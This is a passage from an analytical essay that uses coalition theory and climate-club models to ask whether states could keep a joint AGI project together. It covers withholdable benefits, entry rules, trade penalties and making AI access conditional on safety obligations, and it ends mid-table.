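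But a benefit of 10 is not enough. If a country left, eight others would stay together, and the leaver would get 65.5 instead of the 60 it would get by staying. The larger benefit also strengthens the smaller coalition that a leaver hopes to free ride on. If a club's founders don't know how far ahead its members look, only a benefit of 31.5 is safe.

In their preliminary paper *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, Miller and Watson (2025) examine agreements that countries sustain through repeated dealings. They assume that membership is fixed and that every country can see what the others do. The insiders occasionally get a chance to renegotiate how they and the outsiders should behave.

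Miller and Watson's main result is that insiders can't credibly promise outsiders rewards or punishments beyond the next renegotiation. Outsiders take no part in the renegotiation, so insiders will drop any promise that has become inconvenient. If insiders renegotiate every period, they can influence outsiders only by paying them within that period. In their climate example, insiders pay outsiders to cut emissions. The outsiders cut more than the insiders but get less overall, the opposite of the usual free-riding pattern. By the same reasoning, states outside an AGI club should be wary of a promise to share its benefits many years later.

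### What would a state leaving an AGI project expect?

A joint AGI project may not have many rounds in which states can reward cooperation or respond to a departure. In the repeated ten-country game, full cooperation required countries to value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. That value depends partly on the chance that the game continues. If there were a 60% chance each year that someone would build AGI and end the game, a state could value next year's payoff at most 40% as much as this year's. That is too low for full cooperation in the repeated game, and also too low for ten countries under Battaglini and Harstad's conditions.

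The length of a round also matters. A 60% chance in a year is about 7% in a month. If states could detect a breach and respond within a month, they could value the next round up to 0.93 times as much as the current one, and the repeated game might support cooperation after all. If the others caught only half of all breaches, the minimum value needed for cooperation would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67.

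Departures would also be hard to reverse. A state that left would take its researchers and much of what they had learned, and once it had built its own data centres, it would have less reason to return. This weakens Battaglini and Harstad's mechanism, in which the others wait because they expect the absent country back next period. The situation is closer to Ray and Vohra's rule that coalitions can't change, which favours whichever state can commit first to going its own way.

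The hold-up threat might even backfire. A country outside a climate treaty suffers when the members invest too little in clean energy, but a state racing against an AGI project would be glad if the members put off building data centres. The threat could still work for investments that also benefit the outsider, such as methods for preventing accidents.

Complete collapse seems plausible only if the member that left supplied something the others couldn't replace, such as the most advanced chips. The project might then end even if the remaining members wanted to continue. After most other departures, they would still have each other's money and computing power, and a new rival would give them more reason to pool those resources.

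The best guess is that if one state left, some others would follow, perhaps in groups. A leading state's closest allies might prefer to go with it, while the rest formed a smaller project that could hold. Foresight would then deter some states from leaving, but a project that included every state could still break up.

The ten-country example probably makes leaving look too attractive, however. A country that leaves when eight others remain gets 65.5, of which 64 comes from the efforts of those eight, but the members of an AGI project might be able to withhold most of what they produce.

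## Can the benefits of AGI be withheld from outsiders, and does that escape the paradox?

The small-coalition paradox might not apply to a joint AGI project if its members could withhold most of what they produce from outsiders. How much they could withhold depends on the kind of benefit, and the project would produce at least four kinds.

Lower catastrophic risk is a public good, like a stable climate, so members cannot withhold it from outsiders. They can withhold the finished models, the computing power that runs them and the income they generate. They can also keep a military and economic lead to themselves, but that lead comes at outsiders' expense. Technical knowledge starts out secret but tends to leak.

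| Benefit | Can members withhold it? | Effect on outsiders | Effect on membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower catastrophic risk | no | helps them | lets them free ride |
| Access to models, computing power and income | yes | they go without | draws them in, but members may not want to share |
| Military and economic lead | yes | harms them | pushes them to join, but members may refuse them |
| Technical knowledge | for a time | helps them later | draws them in until it leaks |

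### What a club is for

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share a good such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club is the best size when the saving from one more member equals the loss from crowding. That size is one person or family for a purely private good, but it has no upper limit for a pure public good, because newcomers don't reduce anyone else's benefit and can help to pay.

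An AGI project would have elements of both. Members can copy a trained model at almost no cost, but a chip running one member's work can't run another's at the same time. Suppose members split the project's total cost, C, equally, and crowding from each member's use of the chips costs every member d. With k members, each bears C/k + dk, which is lowest when k = √(C/d). If C is 100 and d is 4, the best size is five members. If C rises to 400, the best size is ten. Expensive training therefore favors having more members, as does plentiful computing power, which lowers d.

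Buchanan warns that his theory applies only if people join for economic reasons, not for camaraderie. Governments may also join out of loyalty to an ally, or refuse to join a project that includes a rival.

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski distinguish Buchanan's clubs, which exist to serve their members, from voluntary clubs, whose main purpose is to produce a public good. Voluntary clubs still need to offer their members something exclusive. *The strength of weakness* (2020), an article on climate clubs, treats voluntary environmental clubs as a type of economic club because they too restrict membership in exchange for excludable benefits.

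A voluntary club also has to ask its members for something in return. Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs* describes a tension in the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary programmes between attracting members and upholding standards. How much good such a club does depends on both how many members it has and what it requires of them. An AGI project that only built a valuable product for its members would be a club of Buchanan's kind. If its purpose were to make AGI safe, it would have to offer the product in exchange for safety work that members would otherwise neglect.

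### How large must the exclusive benefit be?

The ten-country example shows how much a voluntary club has to offer. As before, an exclusive benefit of 31.5 per member is enough to hold all ten countries together, even if they look only one step ahead. More generally, a coalition of k countries holds if the exclusive benefit g is at least V_out(k − 1) − V_in(k). Putting in the two payoff formulas gives

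g ≥ (k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

| Size of the coalition | Exclusive benefit needed per member |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 |

A benefit too small to get all ten countries to cooperate still helps. If g is 10, six countries cooperate instead of three, and their efforts achieve 48% of the possible gain instead of 12%.

In a world of five countries, keeping them all in the coalition would take a benefit worth 32% of what each gets from full cooperation. With ten countries it would take 63%, and with twenty, 81%. An AGI project among a handful of capable states would therefore need a much smaller inducement than a climate treaty among nearly two hundred.

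These figures assume that g has nothing to do with the members' efforts. In an AGI project, members might instead withhold part of what their efforts produce. Let s be the share of members' output that outsiders can't use. A country that leaves the full coalition of ten then gets 81(1 − s) + 0.5, compared with 50 if it stays, so it stays if s is at least 39%. For n countries, the share needed is

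s ≥ (n − 3)/(2(n − 1)),

which is always less than half.

This result is much more hopeful than the one with a fixed g, where the inducement has to keep growing because free riding becomes more attractive as the coalition grows. When members withhold a share of their output, a state that leaves a larger coalition also loses more. The same share holds every smaller coalition together, so the result doesn't depend on whether states foresee further departures. If members could withhold half of all their output, the small-coalition paradox would disappear from this model.

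### When insiders refuse entry

We have assumed so far that one member's exclusive benefit does not reduce another's. That is roughly true of copies of a model, but not of a limited stock of chips or the income from a limited market. Suppose instead that the members share a pot worth 315 equally. With ten members, each country gets exactly the 31.5 it needs to stay.

| Members | Payoff from joint effort | Share of the pot | Member's total | Outsider's payoff |
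|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 157.5 | 167.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 105 | 116.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 63 | 80.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 45 | 72.5 | 51.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 35 | 76.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 31.5 | 81.5 | – |

If the benefits can be withheld from outsiders, other countries want to join, but the founders don't want to admit them. Two founders would each lose 51 by admitting a third country. Five founders would gain slightly if the other five countries all joined at once, but if the newcomers joined one at a time, the founders would be worse off until the last one joined.

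A smaller pot doesn't solve the problem. Three founders would prefer to have all ten countries in the coalition only if the pot were worth less than 165, but each country would then get less than 16.5 from it, too little to keep it from leaving.

The economist Mancur Olson described both attitudes to newcomers in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Firms that keep up the price of their product want fewer competitors, because each sale one firm makes at that price is lost to the others. A group lobbying for lower taxes wants as many supporters as possible, because newcomers can help with the work without taking anything from the others. Olson calls the first kind of group exclusive and the second inclusive. He stresses that the difference depends on the group's goal, so the same firms can be exclusive when they fix prices and inclusive when they lobby. Some trade unions are both, preaching working-class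 solidarity while using apprenticeship rules to keep new workers out of their trade.

The members of a joint AGI project would probably want every country to adopt their safety methods, but as few countries as possible to share their power.

Exclusive groups want few competitors, but they usually need every remaining competitor to take part, because a single firm outside a price agreement can take the others' customers. Similarly, members of a joint AGI project might try to stop more states from becoming able to build AGI, but they could hardly ignore a state that already can. That state could demand large concessions in return for joining.

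Fear of what outsiders might do could make founders more generous. In the example with a pot of 315, three founders would each lose 35 by admitting all seven other countries. If each country left outside ran a risky AGI project that harmed each founder by more than 5, the founders would do better to admit all seven. But this reasoning applies only to states that could plausibly build something dangerous, so poorer countries have little hope of being admitted for this reason.

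### Coalitions that harm outsiders

Outsiders have a reason to join a coalition that harms them, even if joining only spares them the harm. *Stable Organizations with Externalities* (Currarini, 2002) credits the economist Sang-Seung Yi with showing in 1997 that whether coalitions help or harm outsiders is a useful guide to which ones will form. According to *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2009), coalitions that help outsiders tend to stay small, while those that harm outsiders tend to grow, and the full coalition is then typically stable because nobody wants to be left out.

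The result depends on who controls entry. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme 1998) studies firms that form associations to lower their production costs and then compete in the same market. Larger associations lower their members' costs more. If the firms are identical and anyone may join, all of them end up in one association, as Yi and Francis Bloch had already found.

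Belleflamme's formula gives the following scores for ten identical firms. A higher score means a higher profit, and the scores leave out a constant that is the same for every firm.

| Associations | Score in the larger one | Score of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 |
| seven and three | 19 | −25 |
| eight and two | 20 | −46 |
| nine and one | 17 | −71 |
| all ten | 10 | – |

No firm would leave the association of ten, because its score would fall from 10 to −71. But if the members could refuse new entrants, they would stop at eight, leaving the other two firms far worse off than if no association had formed. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, also found that the associations firms form in such a market are unequal and inefficient.

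Restricting entry helped to stabilise climate coalitions in the STACO model, and *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) finds the same more generally for agreements that help outsiders. When a coalition harms outsiders, open entry makes it larger. An AGI project that reduces catastrophic risk and gives its members a military lead would both help outsiders and harm them, so neither entry rule is clearly better for it.

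Differences between members can undo even the hopeful result for open entry. Belleflamme considers four firms, A, B, C and D, whose costs fall by 1, 2, 5 and 6 respectively for each extra member of their association. A leaves the full association because it helps A's rivals much more than it helps A. B then does better by joining A, after which C and then D join them. A then leaves again, so no arrangement is stable. If B's costs fall by 3 instead of 2 for each extra member, A stays out and the other three stay together.

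States could reason the same way as firm A. A government that expected to benefit from AGI might still leave the joint project, giving up valuable technology, just to slow down its main rival if it thought the rival would benefit much more.

A country thinking of leaving also has to consider whether the others would stay together. Currarini points out that what it would prefer depends on whether the coalition helps or harms outsiders. A country leaving a climate treaty hopes that the others will keep to it, whereas a country leaving a trade bloc would rather see the bloc break up. A believable threat to dissolve could therefore keep a country in a climate treaty, but a state that hoped to race ahead of an AGI project would welcome the breakup.

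How the members are connected also matters in Currarini's model. If all ties run through one central member, the others lose contact with each other when it leaves. When a coalition harms outsiders, this makes leaving more attractive to the central member, because it won't face a united group afterwards. Direct ties between all the members make leaving less attractive. By this logic, a joint project that ran entirely on American chips, staff and data centres would be poorly protected against an American exit. The other members could protect themselves by building enough of the project together to continue without the United States.

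### How much can members really withhold?

Developers can only partly keep outsiders from getting frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time. Researchers publish their methods or take them to new employers. Spies can steal a model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and competitors can imitate a model by training their own on its answers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These generally trail the strongest closed models, so outsiders tend to get older technology rather than none. They still need chips to run it, and chips are much harder to copy than parameters.

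The share of the benefits that members withhold depends on how long the delay is relative to how fast the technology's value grows. Suppose outsiders get each advance L months after members do, and the value of having the latest technology doubles every D months. At any moment, members are withholding a share of 1 − 2^(−L/D) of that value. If the delay equals the doubling time, they withhold half, which is enough to hold a full coalition of any size together in the earlier calculation. For ten countries, a delay of 71% of the doubling time is enough.

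Members would therefore need a lead of about eight and a half months if the value doubled every year, but less than three months if it doubled every four months. Fast progress makes a club attractive even if its benefits soon reach outsiders. Once progress slows, the same lead is worth less, and members have more reason to leave.

Leaks can also discourage members from doing the research at all. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998) models identical firms whose research greatly benefits their competitors. A coalition of all the firms would be best for society, but it rarely forms, whether entry is open or restricted, because firms prefer to free ride. Restricting entry does lead to more total research. Yi suggests that governments subsidise research consortia, but there is no world government to subsidise a consortium of states.

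Governments and companies can also restrict access deliberately. A Forethought post on middle powers, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, argues that their access to frontier AI is under threat, citing recent developments with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Forethought expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to come from US companies and run in US data centres. It doesn't recommend that middle powers try to build frontier AI themselves, because catching up would be very hard. If that's right, most countries would lose a lot by being cut off, so access would be a strong reason to join.

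However, AI companies want foreign customers, and a larger market brings them higher prices. Forethought also gives an optimistic argument that much of the economic gain will end up abroad even if the models are American. AI creates value when people combine it with factories, physical labour, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Companies that supply general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small part of the gains, and competition between AI companies would also lower their prices.

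If that is right, a club can't withhold most of the income from AI while it sells access to outsiders. It could refuse to sell, but its members would lose the revenue, and outsiders might turn to China, which Forethought regards as the only other source of frontier AI. The benefit of membership is therefore only the difference between what members get and what outsiders can get without joining. For a state that can rent a nearly equivalent model at a fair price, that difference might be small. It would be much larger if the club reserved its strongest systems for members' armies and laboratories.

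### Is AGI unlike climate change?

Excludability isn't the only argument for treating AGI as a different kind of problem. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) argues that problems such as overfishing become easier to solve as the damage builds up. Overfishing becomes less profitable as fish stocks fall, countries deal with each other repeatedly, and everyone can see the harm. AGI lacks these features because using it doesn't deplete it, the race might have only one round, and outsiders can't easily see a rival's lead or its safety failures.

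The blogger ranks the outcomes for two players and for humanity. In the long run, cooperation on the climate is best for all three. Cooperation on AGI is best for humanity, but each player would prefer to race ahead while the other cooperates. The prize for racing ahead doesn't have to be real, as long as the decision-makers believe in it.

Models of climate clubs may be a poor guide to the states most able to build AGI. Withholding the project's AI systems would be a strong penalty for a state that had no other way to get them, but a weak one for a state that expected to build better ones. For a state that expected to build better systems, the value of winning the race to AGI alone may outweigh anything the club can offer.

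The contrast is too sharp, though, because safety resembles climate change in that if careful development prevents a catastrophe, a state that contributed nothing escapes it too. act65 also concedes that the prize depends on keeping control of the system, and that racing makes control less likely. If both players accepted that, racing would look much less attractive.

Members could in principle share safety methods only with those who join, but they would have little reason to, because an accident in an outsider's laboratory could harm members too. Barrett similarly observes that several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, require members to cooperate on research but don't encourage them to withhold the results from outsiders, probably because doing so would be against the members' own interests.

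Olson gives some reason to expect that safety work would happen anyway. A member with a large enough stake will pay for a public good even if everyone else free rides. A state that would suffer a quarter of the world's losses from an AI catastrophe would be willing to fund an entire safety programme if its benefit to the world were more than four times its cost. But the state would stop expanding the programme once spending another dollar saved the state itself less than a dollar, even if that dollar saved the world nearly four. Smaller states would have even less reason to contribute, which Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

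The same temptation exists inside a club. Suppose the project's models are valuable enough for all ten countries to join, and every member receives them regardless of how much safety work it does. Each member would then do only as much safety work as it would have done alone. Total effort would be 10 instead of 100, even though every country had joined and none wanted to leave. To get the other 90, the project would have to make each member's access to the models depend on its safety work.

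## How do climate clubs work, and what have they achieved?

Climate clubs also make access to a benefit, usually trade, depend on work for the common good. A climate club is a group of countries that agree to cut emissions and give other countries a reason to do the same. The best-known design, proposed in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), has two rules. Members must keep the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at or above an agreed target, through a tax, tradable permits or both. They must also charge a uniform tariff, such as 2%, on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them.

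The tariff is meant to make staying outside more expensive than joining. Nordhaus calls it an external penalty because it comes from trade rather than from the climate problem. Internal penalties, such as cutting emissions less when another country cheats, hurt the countries that impose them. Linking trade to climate policy, known as issue linkage, lets members punish an outsider while they continue to protect the climate.

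### The choice each region faces

A country acting alone prices carbon only at the damage its emissions do within its own borders. If a tonne does $25 of damage worldwide and a tenth of that falls on one country, that country will choose a price of $2.50. Nordhaus estimates that if every country did this, the average price would be about 12% of the best price for the world. In the earlier example of ten equal countries, it would be 10%.

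A country that joins the club has to raise its carbon price to the target, which costs it more than it gains from the slightly cooler climate. A country that stays out keeps its low price but faces the tariff. Nordhaus compared these costs in a model of 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India, using 2011 figures. The model covers a single period, allows only one club and rules out payments between members.

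Suppose the target price is $25, the tariff is 4% and all the other high-income countries have joined. The United States then faces this choice, in billions of dollars a year:

| | If it joins | If it stays out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.6 |
| Benefit of less climate damage | 10.7 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Effect of tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 | 52.3 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

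Without tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion better off outside. With them, it gains $44.1 billion by joining.

Much of that gain wouldn't last, though. The $36.7 billion comes from taxing imports from countries that are still outside, so it disappears once they have all joined. After that, the United States would stay only to avoid facing tariffs itself. Nordhaus estimates that at a tariff of 2%, leaving a club of all 15 regions would cost it $10 billion a year in trade, only a little more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

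### How high a carbon price can a tariff support?

Nordhaus tested 44 versions of the club, combining four target prices from $12.50 to $100 with eleven tariffs from 0% to 10%. For each version he looked for a coalition that no country or group of countries would want to change, which is a more demanding test than internal and external stability. He found such a coalition in 38 versions. In the other six, the membership kept shifting.

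With no tariff, no region joins at any target price. Nordhaus also tried starting with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Without a tariff, that coalition collapsed every time. With a tariff, the result depends on the target price:

| Target price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | all regions at tariffs of 2% or more |
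| $25 | 18% | nine regions at 1%, all at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | about three at 2% (unstable), thirteen at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | about four at 9% (unstable), never all |

With a target carbon price of $50, a 5% tariff is enough to achieve more than 90% of the possible gain from cooperation. But the club mostly fails at a target of $100. At medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than aiming for $50. Most regions would rather pay the tariff than join, and because the club is so small, the tariff applies to little of their trade.

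The cost of joining rises much faster than the target price. In the model, doubling the price doubles a country's emission cuts, and each further cut costs more than the last, so the total cost roughly quadruples. For the United States, the net cost of joining would rise from $8.2 billion a year at $25 to about $33 billion at $50 and $131 billion at $100. The harm a tariff does to an outsider doesn't depend on the target price. If that harm grew in proportion to the tariff, a 10% tariff would cost the United States about $50 billion. That would be enough to keep it in the club at a target price of $50, but far too little at $100.

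How many countries cooperate in a club depends on how serious the problem is, unlike in the standard model without penalties. This is because the club's penalty is separate from the problem and doesn't grow as the problem gets worse. If AI accidents turned out to be twice as damaging and an AI club raised its safety requirements to match, it would need a penalty about four times as large to keep the same members.

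In *Climate Club Futures* (2021), Nordhaus later extended his analysis from one period to many and added rapid progress in clean technology. He found that a club needed both tariffs and better technology to support very ambitious targets, because the emissions cuts would cost too much without the technology and countries would still free ride without the tariffs. The published version, *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021), draws the same conclusion. Cheaper technology lowers the cost of joining, so a tariff that was once too small to persuade countries to join can become large enough. Research that made AI safety work cheaper could help an AI club in the same way.

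### Why members would carry out the threat

Sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them as well as their targets. If Europe sanctions Russian energy companies, for example, Europeans will probably pay more for energy. Targets know that this gives governments a reason to back down.

A small tariff, however, can benefit the members that impose it. When a large economy taxes imports, some foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. These sellers then bear part of the tax, while the importing government collects all of it. As long as the tariff is low, this gain exceeds the loss from buying fewer imports. Members would therefore want to carry out the threat.

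Many economists have instead proposed tailoring the tariff to the carbon content of each product. This seems fairer, because a clean foreign factory would pay less, but Nordhaus argues that these carbon duties are complicated and do little to attract members. They miss emissions from anything a country doesn't export. American coal plants, for example, emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. A uniform tariff puts all of a country's exports at risk and doesn't require customs officials to find out how a factory made each product.

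In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2024) use a newer model to estimate that even the best carbon border taxes would deliver only 3.4% of the emission cuts that an ideal global carbon price would. They estimate that a club like Nordhaus's would deliver 33% to 68%, depending on whether the EU founded it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China.

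The estimated benefit to the countries imposing the tariff can also seem too high. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the *only* member of a club with a 2% tariff, assuming that other countries don't respond to the tax on their exports. If that estimate were right, any country with a large economy would be willing to start a club by itself.

### When outsiders retaliate

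Nordhaus assumes that new trade rules would prohibit retaliation. When Hagen and Schneider (2021) allowed outsiders to retaliate, they found that tariffs made membership less attractive in small coalitions and more attractive in large ones. Tariffs would therefore help only after a large coalition had formed. Even then, the loss of trade could outweigh the benefit to the climate. Hagen and Schneider conclude that the tariffs would work only if both Europe and the United States were members.

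The ten-country example shows why members have more reason to stay in a larger club. Suppose every member is in a tariff war with every outsider, and each war costs both countries 3.6. In a club of three, each member fights seven tariff wars but would fight only two if it left. In a club of ten, there are no tariff wars, but a country that left would fight nine.

| Members | Payoff of a member | Payoff of a member that leaves | Does the club hold? |
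|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −13.7 | 4.3 | no |
| 5 | −0.5 | 7.1 | no |
| 7 | 16.7 | 17.9 | no |
| 8 | 26.8 | 26.3 | yes |
| 9 | 37.9 | 36.7 | yes |
| 10 | 50 | 49.1 | yes |

Without tariffs, a club of three countries would have stayed together, but the tariff war breaks up that club and every other club of up to seven members. If eight countries founded the club together, the other two would join and all ten would stay. The tariff penalty can therefore hold a universal agreement together, but it can also prevent a small club from growing into one.

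### Trade law and poor countries

A tariff on all imports from non-members conflicts with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Nordhaus would rather amend the rules than stretch their existing exceptions. He also warns that a climate club could endanger the open trading system and says countries should accept that risk only if the benefits clearly justify it.

Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, object that amendments are too slow, since the two that WTO members have passed took about twenty years to become law. Their own club would rely on an existing exception for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources. Members would commit to net-zero emissions by 2050, using any policies that WTO rules allow. They would charge non-members up to 10% on most imports and more on carbon-intensive goods.

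Mavroidis and Tarr believe that a WTO panel would accept this, although they admit that it raises unsettled legal questions. The exception requires a reasonable connection between the tariff and its environmental purpose, and opponents would likely argue that this connection is missing. A uniform tariff is powerful partly because it taxes goods that have little to do with emissions.

Poor countries raise a different objection, because a common carbon price can cost them much more than it costs rich countries. In Nordhaus's simulations with a tariff, South Africa joins in only 45% of cases, compared with 88% for Canada. South Africa's economy emits so much carbon that the country faces high costs whether it joins or not.

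Nordhaus suggests that countries below a certain income might not have the same obligations. Mavroidis and Tarr would give developing countries with low emissions five more years to reach net zero and would allow lower tariffs on those that stayed out or fell behind. Developing countries with low emissions per person could also receive money from a fund reserved for members. The largest emitters would get no such concessions, however poor they were. Exempting a major emitter could defeat the club's purpose, though the club would lose little by exempting small ones.

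### Starting with two members

Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, asks how much a few countries could achieve without trying to bring everyone in on equal terms. Countries in the first tier adopt high carbon prices and threaten all other countries, the second tier, with tariffs unless those countries price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average. The first tier sets this fraction as high as it can without provoking a trade war.

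The arrangement also encourages first-tier members to raise their own carbon prices, because the second tier then has to raise its prices too. Iverson compares this to matched giving, in which a donor knows that someone else will add to each donation.

In his main model, three first tiers are stable: the EU with the United States, with the United Kingdom or with Australia. With small payments between countries, all of them would be at least as well off with the EU and the United States in the first tier as with either of the other pairs. Iverson corrected an error in an earlier version of the model and now reports these results:

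| Arrangement | Global emission cuts as a share of the efficient level |
|---|---|
| No cooperation | 7% |
| Ordinary club of the EU and the United States that nobody else joins | 9% |
| Two-tier club whose first-tier members set their prices separately | 16% |
| Two-tier club whose first-tier members cooperate | 32% |

In the best of these cases, the first tier prices carbon at 60% of the global damage it does, and the second tier's price is 43% of the first tier's, or about 26% of the damage. The world cuts emissions about four and a half times as much as it would without cooperation, whereas the ordinary club of the same two members achieves almost nothing.

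This is a promising answer to the problem of starting small, but it depends on how much pressure the second tier would tolerate before retaliating, which Iverson assumes and a real first tier would have to guess. Iverson acknowledges that critics might call the arrangement "neocolonial bullying". He replies that solving the climate problem requires some coercion, and that second-tier countries would gain the most because they would avoid much climate damage while facing lower carbon prices than the leaders.

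### From the ozone layer to the EU's border charge

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best example of a treaty with trade penalties. It restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined. According to Mavroidis and Tarr, 46 countries originally adopted it, and it later became the first environmental treaty in UN history that every country ratified.

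*Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, credits the threat of trade restrictions with part of this success. That part is hard to measure because the protocol also has a fund to help poor countries comply, and many rich countries had their own good reasons to protect the ozone layer. The restrictions probably mattered most for later joiners, because each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. They are weaker evidence for Nordhaus's club, since a restriction on a few chemicals is much easier to accept than a tariff on all goods.

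Nordhaus cites Barrett's review of environmental treaties as broader evidence. Barrett found that few treaties on global public goods get countries to do much more than they would alone, and that these few include external penalties.

Unger's *Climate club politics* reviewed 136 publications and found no climate club that uses tariffs against outsiders. The Climate Club that Germany and the rest of the G7 launched in 2022 has grown to 46 members, but it doesn't penalise countries that stay out. Many other clubs mainly share knowledge and help governments write policies. The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which Brazil launched in 2025 with the support of the EU and China, aims to bring national carbon-pricing schemes closer together, not to penalise countries that lack one.

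Clubs without penalties often attract countries that have little to change. Unger cites research showing that most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either had no coal in their energy mix when they joined or had already made great progress in phasing it out. In the Global Methane Pledge, 160 countries agreed to a collective target of cutting methane emissions by 30% by 2030, but four years after the pledge launched, only a few had concrete plans for doing so.

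The EU has gone further with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026, importers have owed a charge for the emissions from making cement, iron, steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The charge covers the difference between the EU's carbon price and any that the producer paid at home. Importers will pay for their 2026 imports with certificates that go on sale in February 2027. The charge will reach full strength only in 2034, when the EU stops giving its own heavy industry free emission permits.

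The EU mainly aims to protect its producers from competitors that pay less for their emissions. But Corvino (2026), in *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*, explains that EU institutions also hope to persuade other governments to adopt carbon prices. If a foreign government taxes carbon itself, it keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. This incentive could gradually create something like a climate club. Unger doesn't consider the charge a club, however, because it is a domestic EU policy. Mavroidis and Tarr also cite models in which such charges are too weak to reduce emissions worldwide, which is consistent with Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's estimate of 3.4%.

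Charges that create only weak incentives overall can still seriously burden a particular country. Corvino notes that Mozambique sends 74% of its exports of the covered goods to the EU, and that these sales are worth about 7% of its national income. He discusses charging vulnerable countries less, returning some of the revenue to them, and letting their exporters pay partly with carbon credits. Lower charges would ease the burden most directly but would also weaken the incentive to adopt a carbon price.

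### What any club needs from its penalty

Nordhaus's reasoning also applies to penalties other than tariffs and problems other than climate change. The penalty has to be large compared with the cost of joining. The exclusive benefit in the ten-country example had to meet the same condition. A club that can't increase its penalty can instead ask less of its members, as Nordhaus's club does by aiming for $50 rather than $100.

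The countries that matter most may be the hardest to penalise. Böhringer and Rutherford, cited by Iverson, studied whether the EU and China could use tariffs to force the United States back into the Paris Agreement, and concluded that the United States might be "too big to punish". An AGI club that tried to pressure the United States could face the same difficulty.

Members also need to impose the penalty without losing much themselves. In the ten-country example, when one country leaves, each of the other nine loses 8.5. Each would accept a loss of up to that amount to impose a penalty that brought the country back, but would have no reason to keep accepting it if the country stayed away. A profitable tariff avoids this problem, but refusing to sell an outsider something valuable does not, because the seller loses the income.

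Finally, outsiders must not be able to evade the penalty easily. Under the EU's border charge, a foreign manufacturer can avoid paying for its steel by turning it into a finished product first. The European Commission responded in December 2025 by proposing to extend the charge to products such as car parts and household appliances from 2028. Outsiders can also sell to one another, which is easier when the club is small. If they can avoid half of a penalty, it must be twice as large to have the same effect, which may make it too expensive for members to impose.

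## Could access to advanced AI be made conditional on safety obligations?

Nordhaus's club uses a tariff to punish countries that stay out. A coalition that led in AI could instead supply chips, models or computing power only to states that accept safety obligations. This would be another form of issue linkage.

### When does linkage work?

Carraro and Siniscalco proposed in 1997 that countries tie shared research to emission cuts. A country that stopped cutting emissions would then lose access to the research, which might be worth more than what it saved by stopping.

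The ten-country example shows how large the research benefit has to be. Suppose each country gains r from every partner that shares research with it. A member of a coalition of k countries then gets r(k − 1) on top of its payoff from joint effort, and loses all of it by leaving. The coalition holds if

k ≤ 2r + 3.

Without research, this gives the familiar limit of three countries. Seven stay together if r is 2, and all ten do if r is 3.5.

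Linkage can leave coalition members worse off if the research is worth too little. If r is 0.5, linking the two issues enlarges the coalition from three countries to four, and each member gets 15.5, including the research it shares with the other three. Without linkage, all ten countries would share research, and each member of the three-country coalition would get 16. Linkage makes the original members worse off because they lose six research partners and gain only one more country's help with emissions.

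Members may also lose too much by excluding a country, especially one whose research is valuable to them. Suppose r is 3.5 and one country leaves the full coalition. If the other nine stop sharing research with it, each loses 3.5. If this brings the country back, each ends up 8.5 better off than if they had kept sharing while it stayed outside. They should therefore exclude it only if they think there is at least a 29% chance that it will return. If the country were a scientific power whose research was worth 17 to each of the others, the chance would have to be at least 67%.

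In *Back to Kyoto?* (2005), Buchner, Carraro and colleagues examined whether the European Union, Japan and Russia could have brought the United States back into the Kyoto Protocol, after it rejected the treaty, by threatening to stop cooperating with it on research. They concluded that the threat would not have been credible, because the countries making it would have lost by carrying it out.

Finally, linkage is weaker against a country that can do the research itself. If a country that left could replace half of the research it lost, r would have to be 7 instead of 3.5 to keep it in the full coalition. The states most able to build AGI would be in this position.

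### Chips, certificates and shared benefits

Three proposals apply linkage to AI. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify jurisdictions whose AI regulation meets a common standard. Claire Dennis and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, examined in 2025 how and why leading states might share the benefits of AI with others.

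| Proposal | Who gets what | On which condition | Who enforces it |
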